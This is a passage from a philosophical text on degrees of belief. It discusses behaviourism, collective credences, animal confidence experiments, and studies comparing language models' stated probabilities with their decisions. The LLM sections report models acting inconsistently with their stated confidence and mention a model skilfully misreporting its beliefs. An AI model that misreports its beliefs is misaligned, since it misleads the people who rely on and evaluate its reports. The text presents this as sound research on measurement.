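Thoma argues for behaviourism even when the aim is to describe people and explain their choices. She accepts that beliefs and desires cause choices, but denies that the preferences in decision theory stand for them. In her example, she drinks coffee one morning and tea the next. Her flatmate explains that Thoma prefers the taste of coffee, but wanted to stay calm for an important meeting on the second day. An economist cannot model this as a fixed preference for coffee over tea, because she chose each once. The economist has to use much more detailed outcomes, such as drinking tea on a morning with an important meeting, when she is not running late and there is enough left for her flatmate.

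A preference between such detailed outcomes explains very little. If a child swaps one trading card for another and says she did it "because I preferred it", we have not learned what she likes about the card. Thoma thinks good explanations rely on more general desires, such as the desire to stay calm before meetings. We can often infer these from a pattern of choices, and this works equally well whether or not we think the detailed preferences are mental states.

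Thoma also doubts that people usually have such detailed preferences. Someone may make coffee half asleep on an ordinary morning, thinking only about the taste. She would not have made it before an important meeting, so her choices are consistent, but she has never compared the detailed outcomes. A mentalist might say that some unconscious process compared them. Thoma replies that such a process could produce a choice without first producing a preference. If she is right, Dietrich and List are wrong that the preferences in economic models play the role of desires.

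Thoma extends the argument to probability. If probabilities only represent preferences, a behaviourist reading of preference already covers them. To mentalists who hold that probabilities are separate attitudes, she replies that they apply to outcomes as detailed as those in the original argument, or to the states that bring those outcomes about. Few people have an opinion about how likely it is that, on the same morning, it will rain, the bus will be late and the milk will run out.

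This extension is less convincing than the argument about preferences. The economist's model gives a probability to "It will rain", even though that is not a detailed proposition, but it has no comparable place for a general desire for coffee. A mentalist can therefore hold that the woman's credence of 0.7 in rain is a real state, while the probabilities of the detailed states belong only to the theorist's calculations. Thoma allows that people may have degrees of belief about less detailed matters. Moscati, commenting on a related article of hers, agrees that leaving the psychology of choice in a black box has benefits, but complains that she does not weigh them against the drawbacks.

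### Whose credence is a firm's credence?

Economists apply decision theory to firms as well as to people, and *The Economic Agent* argues that in practice they do not equate the agent in their models with a person. Suppose an umbrella company has three directors who decide everything by majority vote, and each has coherent credences about next summer.

| | Wet | Average | Dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
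| Ben | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Chloe | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

A speculator offers the company £31 for a ticket that pays £100 if the summer is wet. Ben thinks the ticket is worth £10 and Chloe thinks it is worth £30, so they outvote Alice and the company sells. Alice and Chloe then vote to sell a similar ticket on an average summer for £31, and Alice and Ben vote to sell one on a dry summer for the same price. The company has now collected £93 and must pay out £100 whatever the weather. The speculator has made a Dutch book against the company, although nobody could make one against any of the directors. Each director would have refused to sell the whole set for £93.

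A behaviourist who identifies credences with prices would say that the company has a credence of 0.3 in each kind of summer. These credences add up to only 0.9, and no director has them. A behaviourist who relies on Savage's theorem would say that the company has no credences, because its choices break the axioms. Neither behaviourist has to say where in the company a credence would be.

Dietrich and List's argument requires us to look for the best theory of the company. Here that is a theory about three directors and a voting rule, because it explains the guaranteed loss and a theory with one coherent set of credences for the whole company does not. We should therefore attribute credences to the directors but not to the company. Another company might average its directors' credences, which gives one third for each kind of summer, and record the result as its official forecast. If the purchasing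 and hiring departments act on the forecast, and analysts revise it when new weather data arrive, the forecast plays much of the role of a belief. It would be the company's credence even though no director shares it. An economist could then leave the directors out of the theory, much as a forest ecologist leaves out the atoms in each tree.

Guala takes a preference to be a disposition to choose in certain ways, given certain beliefs, and holds that different mechanisms can produce it. In people the mechanism is mainly psychological, while in a committee it might be a voting rule, so he does not think that a committee's preferences are mental states. His account explains how economists can use one theory for both people and committees. But because it already refers to the agent's beliefs, it does not explain what a company's beliefs are.

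Thoma's account applies to any company whose choices are consistent, but she also requires the theorist to describe the options as the agent sees them. That is a small concession to mentalism when the agent is one person reaching for a mug, but a larger one when a company's sales director thinks a contract is for 10,000 umbrellas and its lawyer knows it is for 100,000, because it is unclear which of these the company chose.

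Okasha's distinction between describing and prescribing applies to the company whose directors vote. We have to describe what Alice, Ben and Chloe believe to explain why the company loses £7. But we can advise it just by pointing out that its choices guarantee a loss and that averaging the directors' credences would prevent this, which is equally good advice whether or not a company can believe anything.

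## Experiments on confidence in animals

A rat cannot say how sure it is or how much it would pay for a bet, but an experimenter can set it a problem, reward it for right answers, and observe what it will give up before it learns the result. In some experiments, the animal can exchange its answer for a smaller but certain reward. In others, it has to spend time waiting for a reward that may never come.

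### A smaller but certain reward

Suppose a monkey has just judged which way some dots were moving. A right answer earns a drop of juice worth 1, and a wrong answer earns nothing. The monkey can also decline to answer and take a smaller, guaranteed drop worth 0.7. If its credence that it is right is 0.6, answering has an expected utility of 0.6, so it does better to take the guaranteed drop. It does better to answer only if its credence is above 0.7. The guaranteed drop works much like a price in de Finetti's betting definition, except that the experimenter sets the price and the monkey only accepts or refuses it. One choice therefore shows whether the monkey's credence is above or below 0.7, but not its exact value.

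The figure of 0.7 also depends on what the monkey cares about. In many of these experiments, a pause of several seconds follows a wrong answer. If the monkey dislikes the pause as much as losing 0.2 of a drop, and its credence is C, answering is worth C − 0.2 × (1 − C). This equals 0.7 when C is 0.75, so an impatient monkey should opt out more often than a patient one that is equally sure. Experimenters cannot easily find the exact threshold, but they can test whether a monkey opts out on the right occasions.

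Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, studied confidence in two rhesus monkeys over about 150,000 trials. On each trial, a cloud of dots appeared for between 0.1 and 0.9 seconds. Some of the dots moved together in one of two opposite directions, such as left or right, while the rest moved at random. After a delay, the monkey reported the direction by looking at one of two targets. On a random half of the trials, a third target appeared during the delay, at least half a second after the dots had vanished. Looking at it brought a guaranteed reward about 80% as large as the reward for a correct answer. The monkeys could not tell in advance whether they would get this option, so they had good reason to judge the motion on every trial.

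The monkeys took the certain reward more often when fewer dots moved together and when they had seen the dots only briefly. This is weak evidence of confidence, because they could have learned that faint motion seldom leads to juice. Their accuracy when they refused the certain reward is better evidence. Suppose a monkey does 100 equally difficult trials. On 50 of them it gets a clear impression of the motion and has a 90% chance of being right, and on the other 50 it has a 60% chance. If it has to answer every time, it will be right on 75. If it can tell the two kinds of trial apart and takes the certain reward when its chance is 60%, it will be right on 90% of the trials it answers. A monkey that recognised only how difficult the dots were would take the certain reward on a random selection of the 100 trials, and its accuracy on the rest would stay at about 75%.

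At almost every level of difficulty, Kiani and Shadlen's monkeys were more accurate when they had refused the certain reward than when they had not been offered it. This was also true when the researchers replayed exactly the same moving dots, so the monkeys must have been responding to something that varied from trial to trial and was not on the screen.

The researchers also recorded from 70 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, a brain region whose neurons signal planned eye movements. These neurons fire faster as evidence builds up for one target and more slowly as it builds up for the other. When the monkey went on to take the certain reward, the firing had usually settled at an intermediate rate before the third target appeared. The average rate would also have been intermediate if the monkey had firmly settled on "right" in half of these trials and on "left" in the others, but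 then the rates would have varied widely from trial to trial, and they did not.

Kiani and Shadlen explain the results with a model in which the brain keeps a running total, v, of the evidence for one direction over the other. The sign of v determines the monkey's answer. If the two directions are equally common, v also determines how likely each of them is:

p(right | v) / p(left | v) = p(v | right) / p(v | left).

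Suppose the monkey has reached a total that is three times as likely when the dots are moving right as when they are moving left. Its credence in "right" should then be 0.75, which is enough to refuse a certain reward worth 0.7. The monkey should be less confident if it took longer to reach the same total, because a total that builds up slowly has probably come from weak motion, which is more likely to mislead. The researchers fitted the model to the monkeys' opt-outs and to the trials without a certain reward. The model then predicted the monkeys' accuracy after they refused the certain reward, accounting for 95% of the variation.

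In *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025) recorded from populations of neurons in the same area while monkeys answered as soon as they were ready. Just before an answer, the firing carried information about whether it would be correct. Zylberberg and Shadlen show that this information would produce the patterns of confidence that people display, but they do not show that the monkeys used it.

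### Waiting for water

Adam Kepecs and his colleagues trained rats to smell a mixture of two odours and choose a side depending on which odour was stronger. Medical Xpress' *Study shows that laboratory rats calculate confidence to make decisions* (2008) compares this to asking a person whether a blend of blue and green is more blue or more green. Neurons in the rats' orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, fired much more after difficult choices than after easy ones. In a second version of the task, the rats had to wait longer for their reward but could give up at any time and start a new trial. They were more likely to give up when the choice had been uncertain.

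Giving up is a yes-or-no response, like taking the certain drop of juice. In *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014) obtained a graded measure by timing how long each of ten rats would wait for water. After a correct choice, the water arrived after an unpredictable delay of 0.5 to 8 seconds. After a wrong choice, no water came, and the rat had to decide when to leave. The researchers also withheld the water on 10–15% of correct trials to measure how long the rats would wait after choosing correctly.

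The longer a rat waits without getting water, the more likely it is that it chose wrongly. Lak and colleagues work out when it should leave. If C is its confidence when it starts to wait, τ sets how quickly water tends to arrive after a correct choice, and κ is the number of rewards per second it could earn by starting new trials, the best waiting time is

τ × ln( C/(1 − C) × (1 − κτ)/(κτ) ).

In the experiment, τ was 1.5 seconds. If κ is 0.1, a rat that is 50% sure should wait 2.6 seconds from the earliest moment water can arrive, one that is 70% sure should wait 3.9 seconds, and one that is 90% sure should wait 5.9 seconds. The rat that starts 70% sure should be only 46% sure after 1.5 seconds without water and 15% sure after 3.9 seconds, when a new trial becomes the better option.

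The market trader's problem applies here too, because a rat's waiting time depends on what it could gain elsewhere as well as on its confidence. A rat that is 90% sure but could earn 0.27 rewards per second by starting again should also leave after 3.9 seconds. Lak and colleagues therefore treat κ as constant for each rat, so that differences in its waiting times reflect differences in confidence. This assumption is reasonable but not exact, since several of the rats tended to wait longer after a trial on which they had chosen correctly. Even so, waiting times were a good guide to accuracy, which rose from chance on the trials the rats left soonest to nearly perfect on those where they waited longest.

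### Could the animals have learned which problems to avoid?

The main alternative explanation is that the animals represent nothing about how likely they are to be right. A rat may have learned only that mixtures close to half and half seldom bring water, and so it leaves early when it smells one. Psychologists call this learning associative, because it links a stimulus or a response directly with its usual reward. The rat may also have learned that rewards seldom follow slow decisions, in which case it could leave early after any slow decision without estimating its chance of being right.

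The rats' mistakes are a good test of the first explanation. Suppose the mixture is 80% odour A, but the rat's impression of it varies from trial to trial. The rat will wrongly choose B only when its impression falls below 50%. That seldom happens, and when it does the impression is usually only just below 50%, so the rat should be unsure. With a mixture that is 56% A, an impression of 40% is much more common, so the rat can easily be wrong and fairly confident. If waiting reflects confidence, rats should wait longer after easy problems than after hard ones when they are right, and longer after hard problems when they are wrong. A rat that had merely learned to avoid difficult mixtures would wait longer after easy problems whether it was right or wrong.

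If rats have degrees of confidence in their choices, they should be more likely to abandon a wrong choice when the problem was easy. Lak and colleagues found this pattern, and *Choice difficulty and confidence in the brain* (2010) reports it for Kepecs's rats too. Slowness in choosing would have been a poor cue to difficulty for Lak's rats, because they spent almost the same time sniffing every mixture. *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence* reports that, in another experiment with rats, waiting times tracked confidence far better than reaction times did.

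It is harder to rule out the possibility that monkeys opt out when their attention has wandered. They would then be more accurate on the remaining trials, as Kiani and Shadlen found, because they had been paying attention. Lak and colleagues raise this objection and argue that a task should record a choice and a measure of confidence in the same trial. The opt-out task does not, because a monkey that opts out never reveals which direction it would have chosen. The improvement in accuracy does not by itself rule out lapses of attention, although Fetsch, Kiani and colleagues (2014) hold that it does in *Effects of Cortical Microstimulation on Confidence in a Perceptual Decision*. Their experiments stimulating the monkeys' brains provide better evidence, since lapses of attention would not explain why the effect of stimulation depended on which way the dots were moving.

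A learned response to particular smells should also not help in a task with sounds. Masset, Ott and colleagues, in *Behavior- and Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, found rat neurons that signalled confidence whether the rat was judging a smell or a sound. Their firing predicted two different kinds of behaviour.

Experiments on insects have not excluded the associative explanation so thoroughly. In *Honey bees selectively avoid difficult choices*, Perry and Barron rewarded bees with sugar for choosing visual targets in the correct position, above or below a reference mark, and punished them for mistakes. The bees could also leave the chamber without choosing, and Macquarie University's *Honey bees demonstrate decision making process to avoid difficult choices* reports that they left more often as the problem became harder. *Honey bees avoiding decisions*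 (2012), an earlier summary of the work by Perry and Barron, adds that some of the bees, though not all, also opted out in a newly learned task and did better on trials when they could leave.

In The Conversation's *What bees don't know can help them*, one of the researchers points out that the associative explanation may be no simpler than the alternative. To learn to avoid difficult problems, a bee has to tell them from easy ones and weight the two differently, which may take as much processing as computing how uncertain it is. This is a fair reply to anyone who prefers the associative explanation only because it sounds simpler, but it does not show which explanation is true of bees.

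One form of the associative explanation fits all the results from monkeys. A monkey might learn to link the chance of juice with the strength of its internal evidence rather than with the appearance of the dots. Kiani and Shadlen accept that a monkey could learn when to take the certain reward in this way. *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks* describes an artificial neural network that learned a version of the monkeys' task, with a certain reward worth 0.7, only from rewards for good choices. Learning from reward can therefore produce a system that opts out according to its chance of being right.

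This form of the explanation gives good reason to doubt that the monkeys have metacognition, the ability to think about their own thinking, but little reason to deny that they have degrees of belief. For a functionalist, the internal signal can play the role of a credence even if the monkey learned from experience how to use it. People also learn from experience how far to trust what they glimpse in fog.

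### Changing the state inside the animal

Recordings can show that a neuron's firing correlates with an animal's choices, but a mentalist wants to know whether an inner state helps to cause them. Lak and colleagues tested this by silencing part of the rats' orbitofrontal cortex with the drug muscimol. Their main results come from four rats, which received the drug on some days and an inactive solution or no injection on others. On drug days, the rats chose the correct side as often as on other days and waited as long on average. But they gave up sooner after correct choices and waited longer after wrong ones, so their waiting time was a worse guide to whether they had chosen correctly.

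The unchanged average wait makes other explanations less likely. A drug that made rats impatient, or less interested in water, should have shortened their waits in general. Lak and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment in which other researchers silenced the pulvinar of monkeys, a structure deeper in the brain. Those monkeys opted out more often and judged the stimuli as well as before, but they might just have become less attentive or less willing to take risks.

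The drug's effect also depended on where it was delivered. In three other rats, the delivery tubes missed the intended region, and the drug affected neither accuracy nor waiting. In two more, the tubes reached a nearby area that processes smells, and accuracy fell. The main experiment used only four rats, though the main effects appeared in all of them. It also doesn't establish what the orbitofrontal cortex does. Lak and colleagues think that another part of the brain probably computes confidence along with the choice, and that the orbitofrontal cortex receives the result and uses it to predict rewards.

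Fetsch and colleagues changed the evidence itself by stimulating neurons in the visual cortex of two monkeys. On half of the trials, while the monkey watched the dots, they applied a weak electric current to a group of neurons that respond most to motion in a particular direction. If that direction was right, stimulation made the monkey less likely to take the certain reward when the dots were moving right. When the dots were moving left, it made the monkey more likely to take it, as if the current had cancelled part of what the monkey saw.

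The researchers repeated this at 63 sites, over about 53,000 trials. The more stimulation at a site affected the monkeys' judgements of direction, the more it affected when they opted out, with a correlation of 0.87. On average, the current had about the same effect as making an extra 11% of the dots move in the neurons' preferred direction. In separate sessions the researchers made a similar change to the dots themselves, and the monkeys' choices shifted in much the same way.

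The monkeys took the certain reward slightly less often with the weak current than without it, which does not fit the explanation that they noticed something odd about the stimulation and opted out whenever they felt it. A current about ten times as strong, which activated neurons with many different preferred directions, made their judgements worse and raised the rate of opting out from 45% to 49% of trials. The monkeys could therefore signal lower confidence when stimulation impaired their judgements.

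Stimulation never changed which answer earned juice. If the dots were drifting weakly to the left and the current favoured the right, a monkey could refuse a guaranteed reward, choose the wrong direction and lose the juice. A mentalist can describe this as acting on a mistaken belief that the researchers had partly caused. The theorem about capable agents could not be used to detect mistaken beliefs, because it assumed success. In this experiment the mistake is informative because the researchers know what they changed, and the monkey's answer and wager both shifted in the direction they predicted.

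Stimulating the visual cortex changes the evidence, which changes both the choice and the confidence, so it does not separate the two. Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex does separate them, but only by weakening the link between confidence and waiting. Neither experiment set an animal's confidence to a chosen value while leaving its judgement unchanged. Researchers can attempt this more directly in language models.

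An animal's brain can adapt when some of its neurons are silenced. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* (2018) reports that silencing small groups of motion neurons shifted monkeys' choices and confidence, but that the effects faded over tens of minutes. A researcher who silenced the neurons for an hour and averaged the results might wrongly conclude that they contributed little to confidence.

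### Confidence in a choice and credence in a fact

The woman with the umbrella has a credence about the weather, whereas these experiments measure how sure an animal is that its latest choice was right. When there are only two possible answers, credence and confidence are closely related. If a monkey has a credence of 0.7 that the dots moved right, it should be 70% confident if it answers "right" and 30% confident if it answers "left". Kiani and Shadlen accordingly describe the ratio of probabilities in their model as expressing belief in a proposition about the dots, which does not require the monkey to have any belief about itself.

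But the state could also be an expectation of juice, because the monkey gets juice for every right answer and none for wrong ones. We could separate confidence from expected juice by doubling the reward for right answers on some trials. The expected amount of juice would double for the same dots, while the monkey's confidence should stay the same. This would resemble Elliott's test for credence, which holds a state fixed and varies what the agent wants. Experimenters have used guaranteed rewards of different sizes for opting out. In Fetsch's experiment, these ranged from 0.64 to 0.72 of the full reward for one monkey and from 0.75 to 0.82 for the other. But the researchers chose these sizes so that the monkeys would opt out often enough to study, and kept them fixed within each experiment.

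A few experiments come closer to testing for credences about the world. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* reports a test of nine chimpanzees at Edinburgh Zoo. An experimenter hid a grape under one of two cups, either in view of the chimpanzee or behind a screen. After the chimpanzee picked a cup, the experimenter offered to swap it for half a grape. A chimpanzee that saw where the grape went should keep its cup. One that did not should think its cup has a 50% chance of holding the grape. The cup is then worth half a grape on average, so the chimpanzee has much less reason to refuse the swap. The chimpanzees did treat their guesses as less secure than what they had seen. The uncertain proposition in this experiment is about where the grape is, and the chimpanzee's evidence comes from what it saw before choosing.

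Rats and mice also respond to probabilities they learn over many trials. *Uncertainty and reward histories have distinct effects on decisions*, published in January 2026, reports on rats choosing between actions that were rewarded at different rates. When a model of their learning implied that they were fairly sure which action was better, a win from that action influenced their next choice more and a loss influenced it less. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to context-dependent timing under ambiguity*, also from 2026, describes eight mice that adjusted the timing of their responses to the probability of a beep. When researchers silenced the orbitofrontal cortex, the typical response time no longer shifted with that probability. Both studies concern regularities in the animal's surroundings, as the woman's credence in rain does, but neither requires the animal to wager on a proposition.

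A behaviourist can accept all the results on choice and say that the monkeys act as if they assigned probabilities to their answers. This description covers far fewer options than Savage's theorem does, and it is only as precise as our knowledge of how much the monkeys value juice and dislike delays. A greater difficulty is that a monkey shown the same dots twice may answer once and take the certain reward the other time. If the behaviourist describes the options by what is on the screen, the monkey's preferences look inconsistent. Thoma allows the behaviourist to describe options as the agent perceives them, which would remove the inconsistency. But the two perceptions differ mainly in how strongly they indicate one direction, which is very close to the degree of belief that the behaviourist meant to derive from choices. The behaviourist could instead treat the monkey as choosing partly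 at random, but could not then explain why it is more accurate when it refuses the certain reward.

A mentalist can explain both facts by an inner state that varies even when the dots stay the same. There is good evidence that monkeys and rats have such a state, and that it tracks their chance of being right and affects what they do next. This supports the view that they have degrees of belief about what they have just seen or smelled. It gives weaker support to the view that they have credences as general as the woman's, which can affect her decisions about her umbrella, her picnic and her bets. For honeybees, a mentalist's only evidence is the choices they make, so a bee that leaves the chamber may be unsure of the answer or may have learned to avoid that kind of problem.

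## Experiments on the decisions of language models

A monkey makes one choice about each cloud of dots, and it remembers earlier trials. With a language model, researchers can start a fresh conversation for every question, so no answer influences the next. They can describe the same patient many times and ask for a different judgement or decision each time. Smolin and Wilder (2026) used this method in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* to test whether a single degree of belief can account for all of a model's answers about a case.

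### Sixteen questions about each case

Smolin and Wilder took 500 cases from each of three domains. In the first, the model reads a real patient's profile, with details such as age, smoking and income, and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads the transcript of an unfinished game of Werewolf, in which players with hidden roles try to work out who the werewolves are, and judges whether a particular player is one. In the third, it reads about a social science experiment and judges which of two groups of people had the higher average result.

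The researchers put 16 questions to the model about each case. In one, they asked for a probability between 0 and 1. In two more, they asked for the same judgement in multiple-choice form, for example on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 questions called for a decision. One was simply whether to screen the patient for kidney disease, or the equivalent in the other domains. The remaining 12 came with instructions of three kinds:

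- **Threshold:** screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least t.
- **Error costs:** failing to screen a patient who has the disease costs r times as much as screening one who does not.
- **Bet:** accepting the bet gains r points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise, while declining it pays nothing.

An agent that maximises expected utility should respond the same way to these three instructions whenever t = 1/(r + 1). Suppose r is 2 and the agent's credence in disease is p. The bet is worth 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, so the agent should accept it if p is above 1/3. Under the instruction that penalises errors, not screening has an expected loss of 2p and screening has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the agent should screen if p is above 1/3. The matching threshold t is also 1/(2 + 1) = 1/3. Smolin and Wilder also set r to 4, 9 and 19, which gives thresholds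 of 20%, 10% and 5%. A model with a credence of 25% should decline the bet that gains 2 points and accept the other three.

To analyse the answers, they assumed that each case has one number, z, between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the language model's degree of belief. If P is the probability that the model answers yes to a particular decision, then

log( P / (1 − P) ) = α + β × log( z / (1 − z) ).

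The numbers α and β depend on the question and are the same for every patient. Together they determine the degree of belief at which the model switches from answering no to answering yes, and β alone determines how sharply it switches. For a switching point of 0.2, the formula gives these chances of a yes.

| Degree of belief (z) | Gradual switch (β = 1) | Sharp switch (β = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31% | 2% |
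| 0.2 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 63% | 94% |

Smolin and Wilder required β to be positive, so a higher degree of belief can only make a yes more likely. Without some such restriction, a single number could encode any pattern of answers, and successful predictions would not be evidence of belief.

### How much one number predicts

The researchers estimated α and β from most of the cases. For each remaining case, they worked out z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For example, they predicted the 13 decisions from the three probability judgements.

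One of their measures of success is how often the prediction gives a higher rank to a patient the model chose to screen than to one it did not. Guessing would score 0.5, and the most capable of the nine models scored between 0.8 and 0.95. For these models, z also accounted for about 60–90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable, and predictability broadly rose with general ability. Giving each case two numbers instead of one made no detectable difference.

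Smolin and Wilder then used the formula to predict decisions under instructions they had left out when fitting it. For instance, they might fit it to thresholds and bets and use it to predict decisions based on error costs. They also fitted it to two domains and tested it on the third. For the strongest models, the ranking score was close to 1 even when both the instructions and the domain were new. For weaker models, the predictions became significantly less accurate. The result for the strong models is the study's best evidence, because a formula that only captured how a model reacts to words like "smoker" would be useless for predicting votes in Werewolf.

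A single stated probability predicted nearly as well as all the other answers combined. For the best models, it achieved over 90% of the combined answers' improvement over chance. For example, if all the other answers together gave a ranking score of 0.9, where chance is 0.5, the stated probability alone would score at least 0.86.

GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model whose switching points Smolin and Wilder display, switched close to the points that the instructions implied. The wording influenced weaker models, which often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent threshold. Smolin and Wilder still think that these weaker models have degrees of belief, though not ones that work exactly like probabilities. Their method allows for these models because it estimates each switching point instead of assuming that the model follows the instruction. If a model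 always switched at 0.5 when it should have switched at 0.33, its mistakes would be easy to predict.

The prompts told the model to reason before answering. Given a screening threshold of 20%, a model could write that the risk was about 15%, compare the two numbers and decline to screen. Its decisions might depend on an estimate it wrote afresh in each conversation. That would not explain why its estimates for the same patient agreed so well.

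### Bets, diagnoses and stated reasons

Other researchers have found large gaps between what models say and what they do. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025), Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues tested seven older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked each model how likely various future events were, such as one of three leading AI companies having revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They then showed the model the odds from the forecasting site Metaculus and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. At most 79% of any model's bets were on the side its stated belief favoured, and the GPT models often chose the opposite side in a majority of cases.

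The models' choices hardly changed when the researchers gave them a different utility function to maximise, so the models were not betting at random. Six of the seven could also do the arithmetic, as they always took the favourable side when Pal and colleagues offered bets on a fair coin at odds implying a 25% or 75% chance of heads.

The gap was smaller in two other experiments. In one, the models could look up the answers to trivia questions. They generally searched more often when they were less confident, but the relationship was only moderate, and for some models it was close to zero. In the other, the researchers told the models that their answers were wrong. The models tended to stand by the answers they had been more confident in, though this relationship was also moderate.

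*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that makes no assumption about how much a model values each outcome. Suppose a model says that each of 100 patients has a 30% chance of heart disease. In separate conversations about the same patients, it diagnoses 40 as ill and 60 as healthy. If 20 of the 40 turn out to be ill but only 10 of the 60 do, the diagnoses contain information that the stated 30% left out. A rational agent whose real credence was 0.3 for every patient could not have told the two groups apart.

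Yamin and colleagues ran this test on four sets of medical cases with GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. All 16 combinations failed, though the failures were small for most models. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 15% for Llama and about 5–6% for the others. A second test checked whether decisions moved consistently in one direction as the stated probability rose, and only Llama on the fever cases clearly failed it. The researchers prove that a model passes both tests if and only if it behaves like some roughly rational agent that really has the stated beliefs. A model that passed could still be misreporting its beliefs if it did so skilfully.

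In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) compared models' choices with their stated reasons. They asked a model to choose between two options, such as drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and to name the attribute that mattered most. They estimated the weight the model gave each attribute from its earlier choices. Suppose the weights are 2 for efficacy, 1 for adherence and 1.5 for safety. If drug A is one level better on efficacy and adherence, and drug B is one level better on safety, A scores higher by 2 + 1 − 1.5 = 1.5, and efficacy is the main reason. The estimated weights predicted 80.4% of new choices, but the attribute that was the main reason according to the weights matched the one the model named only 61.0% of the time.

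This comparison exaggerates the mismatch. When the weights predict the wrong drug, they pick out an attribute that favours that drug, and we shouldn't expect the model to name that attribute. If models never name an attribute that favours the drug they rejected, the agreement is about 76% when the weights predict the choice correctly. Freedman and Toni also measure something closer to utility than to credence. The woman with the umbrella could state her credence in rain accurately and still be wrong about why she took it.

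### Why the studies disagree

Differences between the models explain part of the disagreement. Smolin and Wilder gave weak and strong models the same tasks and found that the strong ones were much more consistent. In Pal and colleagues' study, models that did better at a task also tended to act more consistently with their stated confidence, with an average correlation of 0.51. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models. No model appears in both studies, so we cannot tell how well Smolin and Wilder's best models would do at Pal's tasks.

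Pal's models could see the market odds when they bet, but the researchers' example of a question about beliefs does not include them. Odds are evidence, so a sensible forecaster might revise her opinion after seeing them. Suppose she first gives an event a probability of 80%, then sees that the market odds imply 40% and settles on 50%. She should bet less than she would have at 80%, but she should still bet that the event will happen, because 50% is more than 40%. Moving part of the way towards the market can therefore explain cautious bets but not bets on the opposite side.

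Another possible explanation is that the models backed the likelier outcome instead of the underpriced one. If a model gives an event a 20% chance and the market price implies 10%, the model should bet on the event. A model that always backed the likelier outcome would bet against it. The coin bets could not have revealed this habit, because neither side of a fair coin is likelier. A mentalist could say that such a model has a credence of 0.2 and bets badly. A behaviourist who inferred the model's credence from the bet alone would have to say that it was below 0.1.

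The results of Yamin and colleagues fit those of Smolin and Wilder better than they first appear to. Wilder worked on both studies, which differ mainly in how they treat a stated probability. Yamin and colleagues test whether the stated number contains everything relevant to the decision, while Smolin and Wilder treat it as an imperfect measurement of the model's belief. If two imprecise thermometers hang in the same room, we can learn something from the second after reading the first, even though both measure the same temperature. Similarly, a model could state a rounded or slightly inaccurate probability in one conversation and decide from the same underlying belief in another. It would then fail Yamin and colleagues' test despite having only one belief about each patient.

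Smolin and Wilder's own data support this explanation. They estimated z from all 16 answers and checked whether each decision contained information about the truth beyond what z provided. They found very little for highly capable models. This test is easier to pass than Yamin's, because the decision being tested is one of the 16 answers used to estimate z.

But imprecise statements can't explain every failure. According to *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models often described their uncertainty accurately but acted as if mistakes carried almost no penalty, even when the researchers specified severe ones. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) also reports mismatches between models' stated beliefs and their moves in a form of chess with hidden information.

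*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that, in models that do not reason before answering, stated confidence generally predicted whether the model would decline to answer better than it predicted whether the model was right. A behaviourist could still accept this stated confidence as a credence, since credences can be wrong, but it would be a poor guide to the truth.

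### Choices made on instruction

The monkeys earned juice for correct answers, but a language model gains nothing by accepting a winning bet, because the points exist only in the prompt. In Jessica Hullman's satirical dialogue *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, an audience member objects that language models cannot respond to incentives. Researchers who use imaginary stakes to measure confidence, as in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), need an answer to this objection.

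One answer is that an instructed choice can reveal a credence without revealing a preference for the prize. Smolin and Wilder ask whether the model would recommend accepting the bet, which makes it more like an adviser than a gambler. Suppose an adviser tells a client to pay $60 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains, but not to pay $80. We can infer that her credence in rain is between 0.6 and 0.8, even if she does not care whether the client makes money. We use the client's utilities to infer the adviser's credence, and have to assume only that she is trying to give advice that suits the client.

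Experiments on language models similarly assume that the model follows the instructions, which is sometimes false. The models that ignored severe penalties may have failed to act on their uncertainty, or they may not have treated the penalties as real. A person might also ignore an imaginary fine of a million pounds for a wrong answer. We cannot tell from the models' choices alone which explanation is correct.

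Some of Smolin and Wilder's questions are also better tests than others. Telling a model to screen a patient if the probability of disease is at least 20% is almost the same as asking whether the probability is at least 20%. If the model's decision matches its stated probability, we learn mainly that two of its reports agree. Questions that give error costs or offer bets are more demanding, because the model has to work out the threshold for itself. The question with no instructions is closest to an ordinary choice, since the model has to decide how bad it is to miss the disease or to order a needless test. But the model may just be repeating medical advice from its training text.

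Smolin and Wilder change the payoffs for the same patient, which comes close to Elliott's test, in which an agent's desires change while its credence stays fixed. But the payoffs are in the prompt, so they are part of the model's evidence. For example, someone who offers 19 points to 1 on kidney disease may seem to think the disease is unlikely. GPT-5.6 Terra's switching points stayed close to the instructed ones, so the payoffs probably had little effect on its estimates.

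A behaviourist who wants to apply Savage's theorem to a model's own preferences faces a different problem, because those preferences may be circular. *Incoherent Values?* describes a search for circular preferences and concludes that language models are not yet fully coherent agents. That finding does not undermine the adviser interpretation, since a good adviser can have incoherent preferences herself.

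### The model, the conversation or the character

Suppose two users describe the same patient to the same language model, and its estimate of the patient's risk of kidney disease is 20% in one conversation and 40% in the other. We could say that the model has no settled credence, or that each conversation involves a different believer.

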